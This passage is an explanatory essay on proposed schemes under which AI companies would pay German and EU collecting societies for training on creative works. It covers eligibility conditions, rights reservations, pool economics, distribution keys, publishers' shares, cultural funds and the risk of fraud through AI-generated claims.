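9. **The rest of the money arrives.** From here on, existing law is fairly complete. A German society has to keep the money separate from its own assets. It normally has nine months after the end of the financial year to pay it out, so money that arrived in 2032 would be due to rights holders by the end of September 2033. The society may miss this deadline if it has an objective reason, such as not yet knowing who is entitled to the money.

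## Which rights holders would qualify for a share?

Rights holders would reportedly earn a share only if they release their work for AI training for free. This condition could be hard to apply to songs, because a songwriter may have co-authors, a publisher, a record label and a contract with GEMA, and these parties may disagree about releasing the work.

### Release, licence or refusal

Under the German condition, rights holders receive a share in return for giving access to their works. Staats would instead give a share to those whose works are licensed for training. A novelist who sold a training licence for €100 would therefore lose her share under the German terms but qualify for one under his. Senftleben would pay every member of a society until the member leaves the scheme. As Staats points out, however, Senftleben wanted in 2023 to pay only those who had not declared a reservation,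 so the German condition is not entirely new.

| What the rights holder does | Reported German terms | Staats | Senftleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases works free of charge | Share | Share, if free permission counts as a licence | Share for society members |
| Sells a training licence | Licence fee only | Licence fee and share | Licence fee only |
| Does nothing | Unclear | No share | Share for society members |
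| Refuses all AI use | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |

The third row matters most because most people will do nothing. If silence counted as release, anyone who had ever posted a photo could qualify. Requiring a declaration would give a society a name, a bank account and a date for each claimant, but many authors would miss out because they had never heard of the scheme.

Senftleben's default is a good compromise for writers. VG Wort already knows who its members are, and those who have not objected give up no further rights, because the text-and-data-mining exception probably already allows AI companies to train on their texts. The default works less well for songwriters because GEMA has already objected on their behalf.

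### Who could withdraw GEMA's reservation?

GEMA declared its repertoire-wide reservation in the legal notice on its website. Its membership contract, as printed after the May 2025 general meeting, expressly authorizes it to do so (GEMA, 2025).

The contract does not mention AI, so it is less clear whether GEMA may also license AI training for all its members. The supplementary agreements for the Suno case gave GEMA the exclusive right to use the songs in AI systems, including for training and in the output. In one version, the parties said they believed the standard contract already covered this. LG München I relied on the supplementary agreements when it decided that GEMA could sue, so the judgment gives GEMA little support for songs without such an agreement.

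GEMA does not seem to be in a hurry to add an AI clause. The agenda for its May 2026 general meeting, *Tagesordnung für die Versammlung der ordentlichen Mitglieder* (2026), lists only one motion on the membership contract. That motion concerned members who fail to report a new address (GEMA, *Entbehrlichkeit der Meldeamtsabfrage bei unterlassener Anzeige von Adressänderungen*, 2026).

GEMA could presumably withdraw its reservation, but withdrawing it completely would open every member's songs to AI use, including the songs of members who object to any involvement with AI.

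A songwriter who has given GEMA exclusive rights to her songs cannot simply permit Suno to use them. GEMA lets members grant free licences only for non-commercial uses, which excludes Suno because it sells subscriptions.

She could also take some of her rights back. The contract lets members exclude particular types of use, but only for all their works at once, so she could not include ten old songs and hold back her new album. It is unclear from the contract whether AI training is a separate type of use. If it is not, she might have to take back a much wider right to copy her music, and GEMA would stop collecting for her CDs as well.

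If she gave notice on 1 August 2031, she would get her online rights back at the end of that year and her other rights at the end of 2032. Companies that already had a GEMA licence could keep using her songs until the licence expired.

A GEMA member's claim to the new payment would pass to GEMA separately from any rights reservation. Members automatically transfer new statutory claims in the area of the rights listed in their contract, unless they revoke the transfer within three months of being told that GEMA plans to collect. GEMA could then hold both a member's claim to the payment and the reservation that prevents the member from receiving it.

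An AI company might also argue that a payment for output with no recognisable song falls outside that area. The wording of GVL's *Wahrnehmungsvertrag Veranstalter* (2024), a contract for event organisers, is safer because it covers all claims to payment that by law only a collecting society can enforce.

The simplest solution would be to let each GEMA member decide. The contract already lets a songwriter forbid the use of a song in a particular advert, and the general meeting could add a similar clause for AI. Changing the scope of the rights requires each member's consent, but GEMA may treat three months of silence as consent. EU legislators could also let a member's own release override a society's reservation.

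This is less of a problem for VG Wort, because it licenses AI use only for companies' internal purposes. Unless its members have given it wider rights, a novelist or her publisher would decide whether a public chatbot may train on her books.

### When the owners disagree

"Forever Young" has three co-authors, one of whom did not sign a supplementary agreement with GEMA. Under German law, any co-author can sue alone to stop an infringement, but all of them must agree to permit a use. The other two could therefore authorise GEMA to take action against Suno, but the Munich court found that they could not give GEMA the AI rights in the song. This is probably why GEMA claimed damages for only four of the six pieces.

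The same rule would let one co-author block a free release. Co-authors may not refuse their consent in bad faith, but an objection to AI training would hardly count as bad faith. The other two would then get no share for the song, even if they had done everything they could to qualify. Legislators could grant them a share anyway, but AI companies would object to paying for a song they were not allowed to use.

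Record labels usually own the rights in the recordings that a company like Suno trains on, so a composer's consent is of little use to a developer if the label refuses. A label might also sell a licence for the recording while the composer releases the composition for free. It would be fairest to treat the two rights separately, so that the composer could receive a share whatever the label did.

This does not work for book publishers, because they often hold the same right as the author. If a novelist has given her publisher exclusive digital rights, the publisher may be able to sell a licence or declare a reservation without asking her, and she would then lose her share.

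### How would a society know who has objected?

Many website operators declare reservations in a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated programs should stay out of. The file applies to a web address, not to a particular song, so the same song may be on YouTube, the singer's own website and a fan page with different instructions on each.

The Suno case shows how difficult it can be to establish whether a rights holder has validly objected to the use of a work. Suno argued that GEMA's legal notice was not machine-readable, was in the wrong place and did not refer to particular songs. GEMA also relied on YouTube's robots.txt file, its terms of use and its barrier against downloading. Suno replied that YouTube had no power to object on behalf of composers, and that the relevant command had been missing from the file until at least June 2025. Each side said the burden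 of proof lay with the other. A collecting society could not settle such disputes for every song before paying its members.

Identifying who qualifies would require a separate list showing who owns each work, whether and since when each owner has released it, and whether anyone has sold a licence. Much of this information already exists for music. GEMA's database names the composers, and the Munich court accepted an entry as an indication of who wrote "Daddy Cool". Newspaper articles would be harder to list because journalists publish far more individual works and often do not register them.

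The list would have to cover individual works, or at least show how much of each person's work is available. If everyone who released something got the same share, a novelist who released one forgotten short story and held back all her bestsellers would get as much as one who released everything.

A European register would save each society from building its own list. A register at the EU Intellectual Property Office was still under discussion in January 2026, when Staats criticised it, and the Commission has not yet presented a bill that could make one binding. The register would need to record releases and objections, with separate entries for a song and its recording.

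A reservation of rights would not stop companies that ignore it. Some AI providers already get around reservations by disguising their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht* (2025), a resolution by the Rundfunkkommission, the body in which the German states coordinate broadcasting policy.

#### From what date does an objection count?

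Suno said it had collected the disputed songs between early 2023 and mid-2024. Suppose a composer whose songs were in that dataset objects in 2031, and the first payments are due for 2032. Her objection would normally apply only to copies made after it, so a model trained on earlier copies of her songs could stay in use.

She would get nothing if eligibility depended on her status in 2032. Basing it on the date of the training would give her a share, but the society would have to know when each company had copied each song for each version of its model. A simpler rule would keep paying her for, say, three years after she objects, by which time most providers will probably have replaced the model.

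A composer who objected in 2022, but whose songs a company copied anyway, could also decide to release them in 2032. She should then qualify from that year on. The law would have to make clear that she kept her claim to damages for the earlier copying.

### Non-members, foreign authors and refusers

A food blogger who has never heard of VG Wort has probably not declared a reservation either, so AI companies can train on her recipes and stories for free. She cannot claim a share unless she joins a society. Until then, her share would probably go to existing members, who therefore have little reason to want the scheme widely advertised. Legislators could require societies to hold back some of the money and let new members claim for the previous three years.

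Foreign songwriters would normally receive payment through their own society, which has an agreement with GEMA. But a songwriter in Nashville may not know that GEMA has declared a reservation that covers her songs. Her own society may have declared no reservation, or may have sold a licence. The societies would have to exchange information about reservations and licences as well as money.

The Berne Convention could also cause difficulties, because it bars countries from making foreign authors' copyright depend on formalities such as registration. If the AI payment is part of copyright, a foreign author could argue that she should not have to register her works to receive it. Legislators could reduce this risk by treating foreign authors as having released their works unless they object, which is another argument for Senftleben's default.

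An illustrator who rejects AI on principle would get nothing under any of the three models. This makes sense if the payment is for the use of her pictures and companies respect her refusal. But the reported German terms suggest that the payment is meant to compensate for competition, which makes her exclusion harder to justify, because she can lose customers to image generators whether or not they were trained on her work. The government would have to explain why another illustrator who lost similar commissions but allowed training deserved compensation when she did not.

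The condition may not put much pressure on her. If a share is worth €10 a year, few people will give up their principles for it. The condition is also meant to persuade rights holders to release works they have held back, but a share that small may not persuade many of them.

### When is a licence worth more than a share?

If AI companies paid €10 million a year for a pool of one million books, and the money were split equally among the books, each would earn €10. A novelist with five books would receive €50. A large publisher's 300,000 books would bring in €3 million for the publisher and its authors.

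If an AI company offered €13 a book for a direct licence, the publisher's catalogue would earn €3.9 million, €900,000 more than in the pool. The novelist would earn only €15 more, far less than a lawyer would cost her. A contract with €3,000 in legal fees would pay off only for someone with more than 1,000 books.

Large companies also have reasons besides money to leave. Recent music licence deals include payment for training, for the output and for its further use, according to slides by Welp (2026). Some also restrict the generated songs to the provider's own platform so they cannot compete elsewhere. Labels can bargain for such limits, unlike composers who release their songs for free.

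If the publisher leaves, the effect on the novelist depends on whether the AI companies would then pay less into the pool. Press reports do not say whether they would.

| | Money in the pool | Per book | Novelist with five books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | €10 million | €10.00 | €50 |
| Publisher leaves, payment stays the same | €10 million | €14.29 | €71 |
| Publisher leaves, payment falls by 30% | €7 million | €10.00 | €50 |
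| Publisher leaves, payment falls by 60% | €4 million | €5.71 | €29 |

The 30% reduction matches the publisher's share of the books. But if the publisher has most of the bestsellers, AI companies will argue that its books account for 60% of the value and that they already pay for those books separately.

A second publisher, with 200,000 books, then has to decide whether to leave. With everyone in the pool, its books earn €2 million, so an offer of €2.4 million would be attractive. If the first publisher has left and the total payment has stayed the same, the second publisher's books earn €2.86 million, and it will probably stay. If the total payment has fallen by 60%, they earn only €1.14 million, and even an offer of €1.2 million could persuade it to leave. In that case, each departure would make the next more likely, until the pool contained mainly books that nobody wanted to license.

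A fixed payment would protect the pool, but AI companies would pay twice for the books that had left it, so they would probably offer less for direct licences. The pool would also push licence prices down, because a developer with free access to 700,000 books has less need to license the others. Specialist books that the developer cannot replace would keep their price.

Publishers may also leave the pool when doing so makes their authors poorer. Suppose the society pays half of the €3 million to the first publisher and half to its authors, while the authors' contracts give them a quarter of any licence fee. If the publisher leaves and sells a licence for only €2.1 million, its own income rises from €1.5 million to €1.575 million, but its authors' income falls from €1.5 million to €525,000.

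Legislators could prevent this by requiring each author's consent before a publisher takes a book out of the pool. They would also have to bar publishers from putting that consent in standard contracts, because few first-time novelists would refuse to sign.

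## How could the money be divided among rights holders?

Even if everyone agreed on who qualifies, no one could tell from a generated ballad which songwriters should get the money, or how much. Senftleben argues that this does not count against collecting societies, since they have long experience with complicated divisions and a large company that licenses its whole catalogue for AI training has the same problem when it pays its authors. But such a company can decide on the division privately, while a society needs a rule that members with opposing interests will vote for.

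The societies would first divide the money among text, music, images and film. Each society would then divide its share among its own rights holders.

### Dividing the money between societies

The private-copying levy is already divided in stages, and the ZPÜ handles the first by splitting the money among collecting societies. For an AI payment, this first stage could matter more than any later stage, because VG Wort cannot pay novelists with money that went to GEMA.

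The societies could divide the AI money in proportion to their existing income, since the figures are already in their annual reports. In 2025 GEMA and GVL together took in about €1,596 million and VG Wort €151 million, while VG Bild-Kunst paid out €47 million. On these figures, music would get 89% of the AI money, text 8% and images less than 3%. The comparison is rough, because it mixes income with payouts and leaves out the film producers' societies. The method is flawed because music earns so much from GEMA's licensing of concerts, radio and streaming, which has nothing to do with how many texts and pictures people generate with AI.

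The kind of sample study that could help to set the rate would also be a better basis for dividing the money. A survey of lost commissions would be less reliable, though it would probably favour illustrators and translators.

The societies also need a fallback for income that fits no category. For cable retransmission, VG Wort allocates 85% to television and 15% to radio if the data do not show which of the two the money belongs to. For AI money, the societies could agree on minimum shares and pay these out at once, so that a dispute over the remainder would not delay them.

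### The legal rules on distribution

Sections 27 to 32 of the Collecting Societies Act give the societies a lot of freedom in dividing the money. A distribution plan must rule out arbitrary decisions, but the Act does not prescribe a formula. If a society manages rights for several groups, such as authors and publishers, it may give each group a fixed share, regardless of which group brought in the rights. Deductions must be reasonable for the services the society provides, and those for administration may not exceed its documented costs.

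The Act is more detailed about people whom a society cannot find. If it misses the nine-month deadline for this reason, it must keep their money in a separate account and look for them. Within three months it must give its members and partner societies the title of the work and the name of the missing person, and within a year after that it must publish this information. The money becomes "non-distributable" three years after the end of the financial year in which the society collected it. What happens to it then depends on the society's own rules. Under VG Wort's *Verteilungsplan* (2026), its current distribution plan, up to half can go to purposes named in its statutes, and the rest goes back to the other rights holders in the same category.

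These rules protect money already assigned to a particular work, such as a schoolbook poem whose author has moved. A flat payment for AI output is not tied to individual works, so nobody would look for an author who had never joined a society.

VG Wort also pays nothing to anyone it owes less than €10 in total over three years, and returns the money to the pot. This is sensible when a bank transfer and the paperwork cost more than the amount owed, but an AI payment could produce many claims this small.

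### How do societies divide flat sums today?

Societies rarely know which works people have copied at home, so they use something they can observe. For novels and children's books, VG Wort uses library loans. Every author whose books appear in its survey of public libraries gets the same amount from the levy on copying, no matter how many books they have written or how often people borrow them.

The amount changes a lot from year to year, so an author could hardly plan a budget around it. It fell from €243.55 per fiction author in 2023 to €88.02 in 2024, according to VG Wort's *Ausschüttungsbeträge im September 2024 für 2023* (2024). Fiction publishers received €1,849.66 in 2023 and €989.44 in 2024.

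Payment for scholarly and other non-fiction books depends partly on length. A book of 101 to 300 pages has a weight of 1, and one of more than 1,100 pages has a weight of 1.5. To qualify, a book normally has to be in at least five libraries across two regional networks. Its author gets one payment for all past and future copying.

VG Wort pays for articles by the page. In 2023 it applied a single rate of €3 to several years of publication, because late claims for 2020 and 2021 would otherwise have used up more than half the budget (VG Wort, 2023). An AI payment that allowed late claims would need a similar safeguard, or a large number of them might reduce the payments to authors who claimed early.

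#### Counting visits to online texts

METIS, VG Wort's system for online texts, comes closest to measuring actual use. An author or publisher puts a digital marker on a web page, and VG Wort counts the visits from Germany. A text normally needs at least 1,800 characters and a minimum number of visits, which VG Wort's administrative board sets. Each text that reaches the minimum earns a flat amount.

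The members changed the rules in May 2025, and the first payout under the new ones is due in September 2027. Popular texts will then get a small bonus of 20% for 15 times the minimum number of visits, and 40% for 150 times. Each visit behind a paywall counts as three. No author can receive more than 0.1% of the total for authors, and no publisher more than 10% of the total for publishers. One fifth of the money is for texts that have no marker but are widely available in other ways, such as e-books in academic libraries.

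These rules deliberately weaken the link between readership and pay. A political scoop with 150 times as many readers as a local theatre review earns only 1.4 times as much. A weak link suits a levy on copying, because nobody knows whether readers copied the scoop or just glanced at it. It would also suit an AI payment, because a model does not necessarily learn more from a text that many people have read.

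#### Radio as a stand-in

Payments to performers and record companies depend more on airtime. Under its plans from 2016, GVL (2025) divided money among performers and among producers in proportion to the recordings and performances that German radio and television broadcast, and under its later plans it still distributes money for copying together with broadcasting income. GEMA often distributes flat sums by adding a percentage to what members earn from uses it can count.

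This saves a lot of work, but it favours music that radio stations play often. A jazz pianist whose recordings are in every training dataset but rarely on the radio would get almost nothing under such a key, while a pop hit released after the model was trained could earn a lot.

VG Wort already has a rule for dividing AI income, but only for income from its licences for use inside companies. It splits this income between fiction, the press, non-fiction books, journals and online texts, in proportions set by its administrative board. It then distributes each share under the existing rules for that field. *Ausschüttung 2026 für 2025* (VG Wort, 2026) describes other payments that combine income from several kinds of use. VG Wort could therefore start paying out AI money without a new system, even if it later replaced these proportions.

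### Which key would be fair for AI money?

The choice of distribution key can reverse the ranking of authors. Suppose €900 is available for three writers. The poet has published 50 poems with 10,000 words in total, the novelist ten novels with one million words, and the blogger 2,000 posts, also with one million words. The novelist receives 80% of the three writers' existing combined income from VG Wort, and the other two receive 10% each.

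| Key | Poet | Novelist | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €300 | €300 | €300 |
| Existing income | €90 | €720 | €90 |
| Number of works | €22 | €4 | €874 |
| Number of words | €4 | €448 | €448 |

Dividing the money by number of works is the worst option, because a novel would earn as much as a blog post. A society could give a novel 100 points and a poem three, but it would again have to argue about what each kind of work is worth. VG Wort uses similar weights for audio recordings of spoken texts, counting a minute of literature eight times as much as a minute of teaching material. Paying by word count would avoid the argument about worth but put poets at a disadvantage, since they may spend a week on four lines.

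Dividing the money based on existing income costs little to administer and is hard to manipulate, and income is at least some evidence that somebody wanted the work. But this method gives the most to people who already earn the most, and nothing to beginners. Equal shares help beginners more, but they also give someone with one short story as much as a full-time writer. A collecting society can limit this by requiring a minimum amount of published work.

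There is also a case for giving new works extra weight. Senftleben points out that AI companies need fresh human works, because models that keep recombining the same material produce duller results and miss current events. A distribution key that counted works from the last ten years twice would reward people who keep producing new works. It would be less fair to an older author whose best-known books contributed more to the models' training.

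### What does the training-data summary reveal?

A society could try to pay only for works that AI companies have used. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, for which the European Commission has supplied a template. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market.

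Providers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains from which they took the most material, which for large companies means the top 10% by amount of content. Providers also have to say whether they trained on licensed data, data from their users or material generated by other AI models. The summary covers general categories, and the Act expressly protects trade secrets.

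Such a summary could show that a provider had collected text from a newspaper's website, but not which articles. If it listed YouTube, a composer would still not know whether her songs were among the videos. A small blog may fall outside the top 10% and so not be listed. The provider must disclose that it bought licences, but not from whom. A model that generates only music may not count as general-purpose, in which case Suno would not have to publish a summary.

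Staats wants legislators to review these limited rules. To distribute the money, the society could give its list of works to an independent auditor without having to publish every title. The auditor could compare the list with the provider's dataset and report only the matches. Matching would be fairly reliable for books with an ISBN, but harder for photographs, which people crop, resize and post without a name.

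Even a perfect list of the works used in training would not show how much each one contributed. A famous poem may appear on thousands of websites and an equally good one on a single page. If the society paid for each copy, the first poet would earn more because the poem had been pirated often. Paying once per work would ignore how much more often the famous poem appeared in the training data.

### Can software trace output back to particular works?

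Attribution methods, which STIM already requires in its AI licence, are meant to identify which training works influenced a particular output. If they were accurate, a society could pay rights holders for a generated song much as it pays them for a song played on the radio.

The simplest method is to search for identical passages. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) presented a tool that compares a language model's answer with the model's entire training text, which runs to trillions of words and word fragments, and shows exact matches within seconds. The tool needs full access to the training data, which the developers of the open model in this study had published. A match does not prove that the model took the passage from that document, since the same phrase may occur in many others. The tool would also be of little help with output that copies no passage.

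To measure a song's influence properly, researchers would have to remove it from the dataset, retrain the model and see what changed. This is impractical for millions of songs. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested a shortcut on a model that turns text descriptions into music. They made the model "unlearn" a generated piece, then checked which training tracks it had become worse at handling. The tracks most affected had probably influenced the piece. They also tested how consistent the results were under different settings and compared them with a simpler search for similar-sounding tracks. They concluded that the method can work for music, but they did not show that it can divide money fairly between two songwriters.

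There is more evidence for images. The computer scientist Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had earlier developed a strict test of attribution methods. They remove the pictures that a method identifies as most influential, retrain the model and check whether it can still produce the same image. If it can, the method has probably identified the wrong pictures. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Wang, Hertzmann, Efros and colleagues trained a search tool to imitate a slow attribution method. The tool took a few seconds per image and was at least 2,500 times faster than earlier methods, with similar or better results.

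Faster computation would make attribution affordable, but a payment system also needs a fair way to convert a ranking into euros. A ranking may be good at identifying the 100 most influential pictures but provide little information about the millions that each contributed a tiny amount. If the society paid only for the top 100, it would ignore most of what the model was trained on. If it paid for all of them, each payment would be so small that errors in the method could easily outweigh the real differences between the pictures' contributions.

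Attribution could also send money to the wrong composers. If a provider pays for a generated song because it competes with human music, the composers who lose work are not always the ones whose songs shaped it. Members also could not check the result themselves, as they can with a list of radio broadcasts. For now, attribution seems more useful for voluntary licences, where both sides can agree to accept its errors, than for dividing a legally required payment.

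### Dividing €20 million

The invented AI company from the earlier calculation owes €20 million for the whole EU. If the societies deduct 10% for their costs, €18 million is left. Suppose they divide this based on a study of AI output, with 40% going to text, 20% to music, 30% to images and 10% to film, and that 1.4 million people in the EU qualify for a share.

The first key gives everyone in a field the same amount. The second bases each person's share on their existing income from their society. It assumes that the top 5% in each field now receive half of the money.

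| Field | Money | People | Equal shares | By income: top 5% | By income: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | €7.2 million | 600,000 | €12.00 | €120 | €6.32 |
| Music | €3.6 million | 400,000 | €9.00 | €90 | €4.74 |
| Images | €5.4 million | 300,000 | €18.00 | €180 | €9.47 |
| Film | €1.8 million | 100,000 | €18.00 | €180 | €9.47 |

In the example, the top 5% would get ten times as much under the income key as under equal shares, while the other 95% would lose almost half. Equal shares might still be voted down, because a society's voting members are often its more successful authors. At VG Wort, voting members are a tiny minority of those entitled to payments.

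The first stage can make an even bigger difference for ordinary members. If the societies split the €18 million in proportion to the German societies' existing income, a musician's equal share would rise from €9 to about €40, and a writer's would fall from €12 to about €2.50. Under VG Wort's €10 rule, a writer with no other income from the society would then get nothing.

The two keys could be combined. For electronic press reviews, VG Wort pays out 20% of the money in equal amounts and the rest according to use. If 20% of the AI money were divided equally and the rest by income, the top writers in the example would get about €98 and the others €7.46. A larger equal share would be reasonable for AI money, at least until there is a better measure of a work's contribution than its author's income.

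### How much should publishers get?

The writers' shares in the table would shrink if publishers received part of them. The dispute over publishers' shares has already taken VG Wort years of work. VG Wort used to give publishers fixed shares of its income from statutory remuneration claims, up to half for scholarly works.

In November 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Reprobel* on a Belgian law that gave publishers half of the money from a levy on copiers. The court held that fair compensation belonged to those who held the reproduction right under EU law, which publishers did not. It ruled that a country could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation without making sure that authors benefited at least indirectly.

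Martin Vogel, a copyright expert and author of scholarly works, had sued VG Wort over the same question in Germany. In April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour, holding that VG Wort could pay publishers only if they held claims of their own, for example because an author had validly transferred one to them. VG Wort then had to demand back roughly €100 million from publishers for 2012 to 2015. Authors could leave their share with the publisher, and some did so to protect small publishing houses.

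Legislators responded in December 2016 by adding section 27a to the Collecting Societies Act. It lets authors agree to a publisher's share once a work has appeared or when they register it. Authors could then decide freely, because they had already signed the publishing contract and the publisher had less power over them. Directive 2019/790 later allowed countries to give publishers a share of their own, and Germany did so in June 2021 by amending section 63a of the Copyright Act. Under section 27b of the Collecting Societies Act, authors now get at least two thirds, unless the society decides otherwise.

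VG Wort's plan now gives fiction authors 70%, newspaper journalists 82.5% and scholarly book authors two thirds. An author who has not granted the publisher any relevant right keeps everything. But scholarly authors get only 25% of the income from AI licences for companies, and their publishers get 75%. Other authors get 70% of that income.

The new payment's category therefore matters a great deal. Of the €12 for a writer in the example, a novelist would keep €8.40. For a translated novel, the author and translator would get €4.20 each, because translators normally receive half of the authors' share. A scholarly author would keep €8 if the payment counted as a statutory remuneration claim, but €3 if VG Wort used its split for AI licences.

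The 2021 rule covers claims that compensate authors for permitted uses of their works, so it would not cover Drexl's claim, which does not depend on any use. To avoid another case like Vogel's, legislators should state in the law whether publishers get a share. Senftleben suggests in his slides that at least part of the money should go directly to creators, as happens with performers' money when recordings are played on the radio. This would protect authors with weak contracts, but publishers also lose readers to AI summaries and will ask why they should not get a share.

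A mistake could be hard to correct. VG Wort does not have to redo a faulty distribution if it took place at least four years ago, or if the average difference per person is below €10. With shares as small as those in the example, most authors could lose half their share through an unlawful plan and never get it back.

### Should part of the money support culture?

Small shares also strengthen the argument for common funds. If the societies reserved 10% of the €18 million, they could award 360 grants of €5,000. A grant of that size could give an illustrator several months to develop a new book. The 1.4 million people in the example would receive only €1.29 less on average.

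The Collecting Societies Act supports the idea in principle. Under section 32, societies should normally promote culturally important works and run welfare schemes for their rights holders, under fixed and fair rules. The deductions vary. For one category of online use, GEMA's *Information about Distribution in the Categories GOP, GOP VR* (2026) lists a 9% commission and another 1% for social and cultural purposes.

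In 2023 Senftleben proposed giving the whole AI payment to the collecting societies' social and cultural funds, to support human creative work. This would have removed the need for a formula to divide the money among rights holders. Staats and Riesenhuber object that the money should go to the rights holders themselves, and Senftleben has since moved closer to this view by proposing a basic payment for every member of a society.

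Staats's objection is a convincing argument against spending all the money on funds, but a weaker one against a small deduction. Authors who would lose €1.29 could reasonably vote for the deduction. A fund also has its own risks, since a jury has to choose 360 people from possibly tens of thousands of applicants, and established artists know better how to apply.

The legal limit on how much a society may reserve depends on the Court of Justice case about VG Wort's subsidies for scholarly publishing. VG Wort reports that the Advocate General gave an opinion in the case on 26 February 2026. Until the limit is clear, a society that reserved a large part of the AI money might have to recalculate everyone's share.

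### Could AI-generated works claim a share?

Somebody could use a chatbot to write 5,000 articles, put them online and claim money meant to compensate human authors for competition from chatbots. German copyright protects only human creations, so a text that a machine wrote on its own should earn nothing from VG Wort. Under the same limit at GEMA, a songwriter who writes her own lyrics and lets Suno compose the tune has a claim for the lyrics but not for the music.

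No software can reliably tell an AI-generated text from a human one, according to Staats in *Update KI* (2025). Even if it could, finding traces of AI would not show that a text is unprotected, because many authors use AI as a tool and still do enough of the work themselves to earn copyright protection. VG Wort therefore asks members who report a text to confirm that it is not purely a product of AI. Staats would also welcome voluntary labels from publishers, since he thinks the labelling duties in the AI Act do not go very far.

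A confirmation deters honest people more than fraudsters, so the distribution key must also help prevent fraud. Dividing the money by number of works would invite abuse, because generating another article takes almost no effort. METIS is better protected because a text needs enough visits from Germany, visits caused by the author or publisher do not count, and a cap limits what one person can earn. But a fraudster could pay someone else to generate the visits. Equal shares per person remove the incentive to produce more texts, but they reward people for inventing additional authors.

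Spot checks would help with both problems. A society could ask a few hundred members a year for drafts, notes or earlier versions. It could start with those who report more works than a person could plausibly write, such as 40 articles a day, and require them to explain how they did it. The society should be more careful with ordinary members, because a novelist may have innocently deleted her drafts, and a wrongful accusation over a €12 payment could damage her reputation.
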